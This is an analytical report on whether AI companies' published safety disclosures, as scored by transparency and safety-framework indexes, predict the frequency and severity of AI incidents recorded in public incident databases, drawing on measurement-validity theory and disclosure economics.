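# Whether AI Companies' Safety Disclosures Predict the Frequency and Severity of Incidents

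## What it would mean for a disclosure score to be valid

AI companies publish documents about safety. Some describe the tests a company ran on a particular model before release. Others set out company policy, such as who may stop a launch or how staff handle reports of abuse. Outsiders can rarely watch this work, so several groups compare the documents with a fixed list of safety measures and publish the share of the list that each company describes. That share, sometimes with heavier weights on some items, is the company's coverage score.

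A regulator or customer who looks up a company's coverage score usually wants to know whether its systems will hurt people. They infer that if company A documents more safety measures than company B, A's systems should cause fewer or milder incidents. An incident here is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and its severity is how bad the harm was on some stated scale. The inference is plausible, but it has several steps, and each can fail.

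### From a documented measure to a prevented harm

A safety measure is disclosed if a public document describes it, implemented if the company uses it, and effective if it reduces harm. For example, a company that runs a chatbot might publish a policy saying that trained staff review, within an hour, every conversation that an automatic filter flags for signs of self-harm. Someone scoring the document would count this measure as disclosed.

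The team may not exist in the form the policy describes. It may cover only conversations in English, or only the company's own app and not the products that other organisations (deployers) have built on the same model. It may have lost its budget six months after publication without anyone updating the page. The score can also be too low. A rival may run a better team but get no point for it, because its lawyers fear that a published promise invites lawsuits and so it never mentions the team.

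Even if the team exists and reads every flagged conversation on time, it can be nearly useless. If the filter looks for explicit words and people in distress write indirectly, reviewers never see the conversations that matter.

Even an effective team may leave the company's incident count unchanged, because exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur, may triple over the same year. Or most of the company's incidents may involve leaked personal data, which self-harm reviewers don't handle. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, their review of 210 benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers run on AI models. They took refusal rates for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku of 97.8 percent on harmful self-harm prompts and 95.1 percent on hateful or toxic ones, and multiplied the failure rates by how often such requests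 appear in real chat logs. Although the refusal rates were close, the estimated failures were far apart, at about 1 query in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. They warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. A benchmark at least tests the model, whereas a coverage score counts descriptions of what the company does.

As a made-up example, suppose 80 percent of the companies that describe a review team run one, and 50 percent of the silent companies do too. Suppose also that a working team prevents a fifth of self-harm incidents, and that these make up a tenth of all incidents. The companies that describe the team can then expect 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.6 percent fewer incidents than if nobody had a team, and the silent companies 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0 percent fewer. One tick on the checklist therefore separates the groups by 0.6 of a percentage point, which no study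 would detect. Thirty ticks of the same quality, if their effects added up, would separate a full score from an empty one by about 18 points, which a careful study might detect. A disclosure score can therefore predict incidents even if each item has a small effect, but not if silent companies are just as likely to run the teams, because then disclosure gives no information about practice.

### What validity means

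Psychologists developed the vocabulary for this kind of problem because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. The classic paper is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). In the simplest kind of study, an investigator gives a test, independently measures some criterion for the same people, and computes a correlation. If the criterion comes some time after the test, the study concerns predictive validity. For a coverage score, that means scoring the documents in one year and counting incidents in the next.

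Construct validity matters when nobody accepts any single criterion as an adequate definition of the quality being measured. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. That correlation shows that the test predicts sweating, but the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more support, because the test might equally measure academic ambition. In their example, the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which one would expect to correlate with a measure of ambition. The near-zero correlations support the anxiety interpretation as much as the high ones do. A coverage score that measured safety should likewise correlate with good results from independent audits and low rates of harm, and should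 have little to do with the size of a company's communications department.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied these ideas to computing systems and treated validity as a matter of degree. They describe convergent validity as agreement with other measures of the same construct that researchers have already shown to be valid. Agreement with measures that haven't been shown to be valid can give a false sense of security. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that the US justice system uses to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its makers count a new arrest as a new offence, so its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same. Two coverage scores that different groups compute from the same company documents could agree for much the same reason. In AI testing, however, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually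 Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently.

Jacobs and Wallach add that predictive validity requires an outcome that is not already part of the measure. If a checklist awards a point for publishing incident reports, companies that earn the point will tend to have more incidents on record because they published them. The correlation between scores and recorded incidents will then partly reflect the design of the checklist.

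In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score and the actions they base on it, so an index can't be valid in general. He extended this principle to scores of institutions and named two threats to validity. A measure can be too narrow. For instance, a checklist of documented safety practices will probably miss whether engineers feel free to raise an alarm. A measure can also pick up things unrelated to its target, as when a company with a large policy staff ticks more boxes than a company with identical practices and a smaller staff.

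Cronbach and Meehl relay the point that a test of intellect stays valid when coaching raises its scores, provided the coaching also improves pupils' thinking at school and not only their test-taking. Similarly, a company that reads the disclosure checklist and adds a paragraph for each item will raise its score whether or not its safety practices improve.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) take a stricter view in *The concept of validity*. They argue that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. In their view, correlations with other things don't determine validity, and researchers should study the process that produces the score.

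Both conditions are hard for coverage scores to meet. Safety may not be a single attribute of a company. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines a much narrower attribute, the tendency of a language model to refuse dangerous requests. It analyses the answers of 81 models to 398 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour. No single underlying tendency explained which models passed which items. A statistical model with separate factors for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted held-out answers better than the best single-factor model (an error of 0.258, against 0.322). The result is limited to those models and that benchmark. But if refusal consists of several separate tendencies, a company's record across privacy, discrimination and cybersecurity probably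 also reflects several attributes, and two companies with equal totals may have little in common.

The immediate cause of a coverage score is a company's decision to publish. The score measures safety in Borsboom's sense only if safer practice influences that decision.

### What a correlation with incidents can settle

Cronbach and Meehl describe a Minnesota survey in which hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher than other hunters on the "psychopathic deviate" scale of a well-known personality test. Clinicians would have predicted this result, and Cronbach and Meehl count it as slight support for the scale. But they call it nonsense to define the scale as a measure of accident-proneness, since professional actors also score high on it. A link between coverage scores and incidents should likewise raise confidence that the score has something to do with safety, by an amount that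 depends on what else could have produced the link.

Incident records, the criterion for judging a disclosure score, are imperfect too. Cronbach and Meehl note that the criterion is sometimes "no more valid than the test". Their example is a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which is hardly a better sign of rigidity than the test itself. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that arrest records mix offending with surveillance, detection and recording, and that the same count of disease cases can come from few infections and good detection or from many infections and poor detection. Similarly, the number of recorded incidents depends on exposure, the harm rate (how many incidents truly occur per unit of exposure) and the recording probability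 (the chance that an incident is recorded). Forty recorded incidents could mean 100 real ones with 40 percent recorded, or 400 with 10 percent recorded. Distinguishing these cases takes outside information about detection, because more records of the same kind would not help.

A failed prediction is therefore hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory linking the construct to the outcome is wrong, or the study did not test the link properly. If a study finds no correlation between coverage scores and later incidents, the scores may not measure what they are meant to. But the documented measures may also prevent harms too rare to appear in a small sample, or the incident data may be too poor to reveal a correlation.

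Cronbach and Meehl also hold that nobody can keep claiming a test reflects a construct despite repeated negative results. If a safety index's scores never predicted anything about harm across several decent datasets, its makers could no longer reasonably claim that it was valid.

### Openness and safety are separate claims

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." People draw at least two inferences from a coverage score, and each needs different evidence. One is that a high-scoring company is open about its safety work. To check this, a second reader can score the same documents to see whether the totals match, and researchers can ask whether the list of scored items covers what a well-informed outsider would want to know. Incidents are hardly relevant to this inference, because a company can describe its measures fully and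 candidly and still cause a great deal of harm.

The other inference is that a high-scoring company is safer, which depends on whether the company follows the practices it discloses and whether those practices work. An index may be valid only as a measure of openness. It would still be useful, since journalists and regulators cannot question a safety practice they have never heard of, but it would mislead readers who took it as a ranking of safety.

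### Why companies disclose, and the sign each reason implies

Whether a company's openness is evidence of its safety depends largely on why it chooses to be open. Accounting researchers have debated for decades why companies disclose financial and environmental information. Depending on the theory, companies with higher coverage scores should have either fewer incidents or more.

One line of theory starts from a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia, whose later survey, *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), grouped such work under "discretionary-based disclosure". In the model, as described in Zhu's lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, a manager observes news about the firm's value and chooses whether to publish it. Publishing costs the firm something, for instance because competitors learn from it. If the manager withholds the news, investors infer that it falls below some threshold and price the firm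 accordingly. In equilibrium, managers publish news above the threshold and withhold the rest.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose each company's safety quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and disclosure costs 0.2 on the same scale. If companies below a threshold x stay silent, outsiders value a silent company at the average of that group, x/2. A company exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between silence and disclosure, so x − 0.2 = x/2, which gives x = 0.4. The silent companies then average 0.2 and the disclosing ones 0.7, so disclosure should correlate negatively with incidents. If disclosure cost nothing, the threshold would drop to zero and every company would disclose, because outsiders would assume a silent company was the worst.

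The negative correlation depends on two assumptions. Models of this kind mostly assume that whatever a manager discloses is true, and the version above also gives every company the same disclosure cost. One developer might face a cost of 0.5 because its safety methods are also trade secrets or because describing them would help attackers. Its threshold would then be 1, and it would never disclose, however careful it was. Differences in cost weaken the correlation even if nobody lies.

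Legitimacy theory predicts the opposite, a positive correlation between coverage scores and incidents. According to the theory, a company needs public approval to operate, and when its conduct draws criticism it publishes more to repair its standing. The companies with the worst records have the most to explain, so they write the longest documents. A positive correlation would not mean that the documents cause harm, or even that the measures in them are fake. A company may adopt a real measure after a scandal and still have more incidents than a rival that never had one.

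Disclosure may also be boilerplate. Copying a competitor's paragraph about responsible development takes almost no effort, and once everyone has copied it, a company's score carries no information about its practice, so the expected correlation with incidents is about zero. If nearly every company scores near the top of the scale, there is also very little variation in scores for incidents to correlate with.

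However, the sign of the correlation is not enough to identify the motive. If some companies disclose to signal good practice and others to answer critics, the two effects may cancel, making the disclosures look like boilerplate. A positive correlation can also arise without a defensive motive if open companies report their incidents more freely. Timing is a better clue. If legitimacy theory is right, the incident and the criticism come first and the longer document follows. If companies disclose to signal good practice, their scores should be high before any trouble, and they should later have fewer incidents than companies that stayed quiet.

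## How coverage scores are built and how far they agree

Testing any of these explanations requires a score for each company, which depends partly on who computes it. Scorers write a list of measures, collect documents, decide how much detail earns credit, weight each measure and add up the results. Two groups working from the same company's documents can make different choices at every step.

### The arithmetic of a score

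Suppose a list has n measures. Let dᵢ be the credit a company gets for measure i, from 0 for silence to 1 for a full description, and let wᵢ be the weight of that measure. The coverage score is

C = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

With equal weights and all-or-nothing credit, C is the share of the listed measures that the company describes. In the following made-up example, two companies are scored on five measures under two sets of weights that each add up to 100.

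| Measure | Company A describes it | Company B describes it | Equal weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | yes | yes | 20 | 20 |
| Access for outside testers before release | yes | no | 20 | 40 |
| Rules on who may use the model, and for what | no | yes | 20 | 15 |
| Rewards for people who report flaws | no | yes | 20 | 15 |
| An executive in charge of risk | no | no | 20 | 10 |
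| **Score** | | | A 40, B 60 | A 60, B 50 |

B scores higher than A under equal weights. If the scorer doubles the weight on outside testing and lowers the weights on the last three measures to compensate, A scores higher, although neither company's disclosures have changed. Measures that both companies describe, or that neither does, don't affect the difference between their scores. A leads when the measures only A describes have more total weight than the measures only B describes. Under equal weights, these totals are 20 for A and 40 for B. Under the second set of weights, they are 40 for A and 30 for B.

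Nobody knows the right weights for predicting harm. A researcher could choose the weights that best fit past incidents, but would then need new incidents to test the score. Data on a dozen or so companies is also too little to estimate separate weights for 65 or 100 measures. In practice, the weights come from somebody's judgement about what matters.

### What goes on the list

The longest-running of the current indexes measures openness about all of model development, not just safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, on 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data, hardware, energy and water. Thirty cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36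 cover how people get it and use it. A company gets one point for publishing its water consumption, the same as for publishing its whistleblower policy. That makes sense for a transparency index, but publishing water consumption is no reason to expect fewer incidents, so a good part of the total score is noise for a study of harm.

Scores on the index are also hard to compare across years. The average was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. In 2024 the team began asking companies to submit reports, and the companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the rise. For 2025 the team rewrote the list. Fifty-five indicators were new, only nine stayed the same, and several became stricter. For example, companies could earn a point on one older indicator with any clear description of a model's capabilities, even one as broad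 as "text generation". Its replacement requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically trained for. The fall from 58 to 41 is therefore partly due to changes in the test, but some of it reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs published its computing, energy and emissions figures in 2024 but not in 2025.

Other groups score safety documents directly. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they identify and limit catastrophic risks such as AI helping people make biological weapons. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. A framework that combined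 the best passage any company had written on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. The researchers suggest that closing this gap could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", an assumption that a comparison with incidents would test.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the companies' own eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The 16 signatories they scored averaged 53 percent. Eleven of them scored zero for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some signatories largely don't develop models, however, so a zero there need not mean carelessness. Any single list applied to companies with different businesses will produce some scores like this.

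The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more kinds of evidence than any of these. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave seven experts a file on each of nine companies. The experts graded each company in six domains, which together contain 37 indicators. The domains include risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and current harms.

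Cheaper methods rely on software. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) draws on the European Union's AI Act and an earlier edition of the Stanford-led transparency index for its list for scoring the documentation of individual models. The researchers used language models to score 50 AI models for less than three dollars in total. The text lists 23 subsections, but the scoring table has 36 rows.

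The maintainer of the *LLM Safety Mechanisms Explorer*, an online dataset of safety techniques in large language models, built its list from company documents and merged overlapping techniques over months of revision. Such a list tends to leave out whatever no company mentions. SaferAI drew its criteria from other industries, and the 12 companies it assessed scored between 0 and 10 percent on having a process to find risks that nobody has yet identified. If SaferAI had taken its criteria from what companies already publish, it would probably have omitted this one, and every company would have scored higher.

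| Assessment | Items | Scored | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 100 | 13 developers | IBM, 95 of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| Stelling and colleagues | 65 | 12 companies | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 30 | 16 companies | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Future of Life Institute | 37 | 9 companies | Anthropic, 2.66 of 4.3 | Mistral, 0.33 |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 36 rows | 50 models | xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, about 80% | most providers below 60% |

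### Which documents count

A company's score also depends on where the scorers look. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. SaferAI's previous assessment, in 2024, used every public document, but the researchers decided this favoured large companies, which publish more. They also wanted to score standing commitments rather than reports of one-off work. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (letting testers attack a model without a fixed script) in a 2022 research paper. If its framework doesn't mention the practice, outsiders can't tell whether the company still does it or stopped after one experiment.

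The White House scoring accepts as evidence anything a company had released itself by the end of 2024, but excludes leaks and journalism. Wang and colleagues point out that this lets companies control their own scores. A zero in their data means only that the search did not find enough evidence, and they note that companies remove old documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep. Securities filings, where companies also describe AI risks, contribute little to any of these scores.

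Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports for the index, and the team compiled reports for six more from public sources. The other ten, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, received no score. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, and the researchers conclude that a company's effort strongly affects its score. Any correlation between these scores and incidents would therefore partly reflect how willing companies were to complete a long report.

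### Credit and weight

Strict yes-or-no scoring is easier to apply consistently, but it loses detail. SaferAI's researchers instead used seven levels, including 0 percent for no mention, 10 percent for a bare acknowledgement, and 100 percent for exemplary treatment. A statement that "we may consider" something scores lower than one that "we will" do it. The researchers note that a company can still score well for having danger thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch anything.

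The transparency index sometimes gives developers points for admitting they don't know something. For example, a developer can earn the point for energy use by stating that it doesn't know the figure and naming the cloud provider that does. This fairly rewards candour, but it further weakens the link between the score and what the company does.

Mamirov and colleagues' scheme uses explicit weights, with 25 percent of the total for safety evaluation, 20 percent for critical risks such as cyberattacks, and 4 percent for risk mitigations. Reporting a model's token count (how much text it can handle) is worth 2 points, while reporting the results of red-teaming is worth 1. The scheme gives far more weight to tests that find problems than to safeguards that would stop those problems from reaching users. Nearly the opposite weighting might be better for forecasting incidents.

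Averaging also creates implicit weights. The Future of Life Institute let each panellist decide how to weight the indicators within a domain, then counted every domain equally towards the overall grade. Information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four, so an average indicator in existential safety counts two and a half times as much as one in information sharing. The White House scoring splits the commitment on public reporting into seven indicators and the one on model weights into three. OpenAI's score of 83.3 percent matches 25 of 30 indicators, which suggests that each indicator counts equally and that public reporting therefore counts more than twice as much as model-weight security.

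### Whether a second reader would give the same score

For the 2025 transparency index, two people independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4 percent, up from about 85 percent in both earlier editions. Raw agreement overstates reliability on any yes-or-no scale, because two people who guessed would also often agree. The average score was about 31 points before the companies replied to their draft scores. Two scorers who awarded points at random at that rate would agree 0.31² + 0.69², or 57 percent, of the time. The scorers therefore achieved (89.4 − 57) / (100 − 57), or about 75 percent, of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is decent for a judgement of this kind.

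The disagreements came to about 10.6 indicators per company. Settling each one by coin toss would typically have moved a company's total by only 1.6 points, on an index where totals run from 14 to 95. Missing information had a much larger effect. When Wan and colleagues sent the drafts to the companies, the replies raised scores by 9.71 points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs. Part of that rise reflects new disclosures that the index prompted, so not all of it is error.

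The team also ran an AI agent on the six companies that had not submitted reports and compared its results with those of the human searchers. For each company, the agent missed information that people had found on 4 to 16 indicators (mean 8) and found information that people had missed on 8 to 17 (mean 13). Its extra finds mostly concerned how people use the model after release, where the information is scattered across many web pages. The agent also returned passages that only looked relevant, which an expert had to remove. An index that relies on people alone will therefore tend to miss disclosures, while an automated one will miss some and count irrelevant passages as disclosures.

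This makes the fully automated scores hard to trust. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models label each subsection as detailed, mentioned or absent and took the majority vote, but they don't report checking the labels against human readers. A vote helps only if the models make different mistakes. If each model is wrong on a fifth of the labels and the mistakes are independent, at least two of the three will be wrong about 10 percent of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 20 percent of the time, like a single model. All three also read the same search results, so if the search misses a document, they all miss it. The right passage can also be hard to find within a document. In 100 model cards (the summary sheets that developers publish with their models), the researchers counted 947 different section names, and information about usage alone appeared under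 97.

The software behind the *LLM Safety Mechanisms Explorer* first retrieves passages that resemble a catalogue description of each technique. Another model then checks whether the passage supports the match, and Anthropic's Claude does the final extraction. The maintainer labels a match as high confidence when the checking model's score exceeds 85 percent. That score measures the software's certainty, which could differ widely from the share of matches that are correct. Until the hand-labelling used to tune the thresholds is finished, a company may appear to use more techniques simply because its wording is close to the catalogue's.

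Using more than one expert doesn't automatically produce a measure of reliability. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the frameworks' four dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything until few disagreements remained. Nobody knows how much two independent scorers would have differed, but the researchers published the quotes and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so someone could find out. The Future of Life Institute keeps its panellists' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how far they agreed. Its report also lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the grade table and a C+ in the text.

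### Where the indexes disagree

Assessments disagree on whether Meta or Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, scores higher. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, but they report that AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The Future of Life Institute also scores Google DeepMind higher, at 2.01 against Meta's 1.32, and Google outranks Meta on the transparency index.

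SaferAI explains its ranking by saying that it scored only explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes concrete catastrophe scenarios and covers monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other assessments also credit published safety research and model cards, so SaferAI's researchers see the rankings as complementary. That is fair for describing each company's documents, but a reader who wants to know which company is safer has to choose between the rankings.

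SaferAI's ranking of the two also depends on how it weights its dimensions. Meta scored 1 point higher than Google DeepMind on risk identification, 6 higher on risk analysis and 3 higher on governance, but 7 lower on risk treatment (the safeguards themselves). The four dimensions count equally, so Meta ranks just ahead. If risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8 to 21.0.

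xAI moves much further. It shares last place on the transparency index, with 14 points, and fails the Future of Life Institute's index, yet it belongs to the leading group in the *AI Transparency Atlas*, at about 80 percent. The two lists differ a good deal, but so do the documents. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, xAI's flagship model as of May 2025. xAI later released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results, and then published one for Grok 4.1 in November, which Mamirov and colleagues examined. IBM, with the highest score in the history of the transparency index, doesn't make the top six in the White House scoring, and gets zero there for securing model weights.

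SaferAI's assessment and the Future of Life Institute's also show some agreement. Five companies appear in both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their order is the same except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders would match that well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the assessments are not independent, because the institute took the indicators for its safety-frameworks domain from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence for that domain. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence, as with the tools that predict reoffending.

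### Incidents and test results inside the score

In its Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute added an indicator called Major Safety Incidents & Response to the domain on current harms. The file for the panel listed lawsuits over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, the sexualised images of real people that xAI's Grok produced in bulk, and a $375 million jury award against Meta in a child-safety case. The panel had good reason to consider these, since they are what many readers care about most. In a study of whether scores predict incidents, however, using this indicator breaks Jacobs and Wallach's rule that the measure must not include the outcome.

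Including incident counts in a score can make disclosure seem to predict incidents when it doesn't. Suppose disclosure makes up four fifths of a score's weight and is unrelated to incidents, while a low number of incidents this year makes up the other fifth. Suppose also that incident counts in successive years correlate at 0.8, as they might when the same popular products keep causing trouble. If both parts vary equally before weighting, the score's correlation with next year's incidents will be −0.2 × 0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.2²), or about −0.19, so higher scores will tend to go with fewer incidents. Scoring the companies before next year's incidents occur doesn't remove the problem, because this year's count still helps predict next year's.

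The published grades indicate the size of the effect. xAI scores 0.65 overall and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, scores 0.88, with each overall score being the average of six domains. In the current harms domain, xAI got an F (below 0.7 on the institute's scale) and Z.ai got a C− (1.7 to 2.0). Without that domain, xAI's average is between 0.64 and 0.78 and Z.ai's is between 0.66 and 0.72. These are about level, so the whole gap between the two companies comes from the domain that contains the incidents.

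Four of the nine indicators in that domain are results on safety benchmarks, and others cover privacy, watermarks and military contracts. The panel gave one grade per domain, so a researcher can't remove the incidents alone. A researcher could drop the whole domain, but reading about Grok's images may also have made panellists grade xAI's governance more strictly. The incident file also includes different kinds of harm. Its entry for Mistral concerns hackers who stole the company's source code, a harm that its AI system didn't cause.

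If a score that includes benchmark results predicts incidents, the link may come from how the models behave rather than from what the companies disclosed. Most of the other indexes avoid this problem by giving credit for publishing a test, whatever the result. Survey answers cause a similar problem. Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, and simply answering it counts as one of the 37 indicators. The institute publishes the answers, but they were not public before then, so a score that uses them can't show what a customer would have learned from the company's website.

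Two of the transparency index's 100 indicators push the correlation the other way, because developers earn points for disclosing security and misuse incidents. Dropping both would change a developer's total by at most two points. SaferAI's scores and the White House scoring are better suited to comparison with incidents, because they are based on what companies wrote, not on news reports of harm.

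The Explorer holds both coverage and incident data but keeps them separate, which is right in principle. Its incident register, *Safety Incidents*, takes cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and sorts them by provider, severity and type of risk. Where possible, it also links each case to the safety techniques that failed or were bypassed. These links need caution because a case is easier to link to a technique that the company has documented, so companies that document more may seem to have more techniques that fail.

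### Documents that change after scoring

Each score applies to one version of a company's safety framework, and companies revise their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments vaguer or weaker without clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. The researchers say Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceed the draft's thresholds. The team rescored the affected criteria when companies updated their frameworks during the assessment, but the scores don't cover later updates. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for a version from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

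The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised that replacement for retreating from an earlier promise to pause development. Anyone who compares Anthropic's current SaferAI score with incidents from the summer of 2026 is using the wrong text. This change was public, but if a company edits a page without announcing it, a researcher may not know that another version exists. For example, if a company deletes a promise in April and a scorer reads the page in June, an incident in March will be matched with a score that omits the promise, although the promise was still in force.

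Errors of this kind usually make a real link look weaker. Suppose a measure cuts incidents by 10 percent, companies have it in place in half of the months studied, and the researcher mislabels one month in five. A fifth of the months labelled as having the measure then lack it, a fifth of those labelled as lacking it have it, and the apparent cut shrinks to about 6 percent. The error is worse if companies rewrite their documents after an incident, because the mislabelled months are then not a random selection.

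Publication dates are also a poor guide to when companies made the disclosures being scored. The transparency index appeared in December 2025, but most of the reports behind it date from May and June. The White House scoring came out in 2025 and uses evidence only up to the end of 2024. A study that dates the scores by publication will therefore place the disclosures at least half a year too late. To avoid this, researchers need dated copies of the documents. The quotes that SaferAI published with its scores preserve at least some of the wording that companies have since replaced.

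## How incident databases become a measure of frequency and severity

The comparison requires a record of what went wrong at each company as well as a dated coverage score. No regulator publishes such a record for AI as a whole, so researchers use public databases that editors, volunteers or software compile, mostly from news reports. Before the entries can be used as data, someone has to decide what counts as one incident, which company it belongs to and how bad it was, and reasonable people make these decisions differently.

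### What each database counts

The AI Incident Database grew out of work that Sean McGregor began in late 2018. Its editors accept near misses and unproven allegations as well as confirmed harms, provided an AI system seems to have played a part. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, but few people do. An editor reviews each report before publication. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that in May 2024 seven submitters, one of them listed as "Anonymous", had supplied about 70 percent of the incidents. Two years later, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 123 named contributors, most of whom submit articles they happen to read.

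The editors give all reports about one event the same incident number. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counts 4,743 reports on 962 incidents as of March 2025, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. Counting reports instead of incidents would mostly measure press coverage.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them, but it covers controversies as well as incidents. One entry concerns scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions. Agarwal and Nene point out that this isn't an incident under the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which requires harm or an infringement of rights. In May 2024 the repository held 905 entries, compared with 657 in the AI Incident Database.

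The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is automated. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. In spring 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so counting every entry as an incident would have overstated the number of incidents by 58 percent. The monitor's total rose from about 15,800 in mid-June to about 19,200 in mid-November, or roughly 21 entries a day, while the AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May through July.

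| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC repository | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Alleged or confirmed harms and near misses | Incidents and controversies | Incidents and, under a separate label, hazards |
| Who enters it | The public submits, editors review | The public submits, reviewers check | Language models sort news articles |
| Size | 1,460 in spring 2026, numbering since past 1,780 | 905 in May 2024 | About 19,200 incidents and hazards in November 2026 |
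| Grouping | Editors file all reports of an event under one number | One entry per event or controversy | Software clusters articles within a four-day window |

News about an incident often continues for months, through lawsuits, hearings and feature articles, and the software may count an article published more than four days after the others as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, so an apparent rise of nearly tenfold became a threefold rise based on only four cases.

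The monitor's entries for 18 November 2026 count several news stories about one problem as several events. At least five concern exam cheating with AI in South Korea. They cover a government crackdown, a trade in cheating devices, unverified boasts online, a tally of detected cases and a police investigation. The software labelled three of them incidents and two hazards. It also labelled as an incident a German survey in which 20 percent of patients said they had ignored a doctor's recommendation after consulting a chatbot. Each of these labels is defensible on its own.

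Dates can also mislead, because an entry may carry the date of news coverage rather than the date of the harm. An OECD entry dated 5 October 2026 concerns a woman who died by suicide after using ChatGPT as a therapist, but the news that day was an interview in which a publicist tried to keep OpenAI's chief executive from discussing her death.

For reasons like these, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, left the OECD monitor out of their study of 499 incidents and used only the two databases with human review. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, used all three to study harms to children. After removing duplicates, they had 1,143 incidents from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. A study of the same harm could therefore rest on a few dozen cases or more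 than a thousand, depending on which source the researcher used.

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that he wanted the AI Incident Database to give AI a shared record of failures that everyone can learn from, like those in aviation and nuclear power. He calls the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world", but adds that its criteria for accepting incidents are still changing after eight years. He had also hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, though this has mostly not happened.

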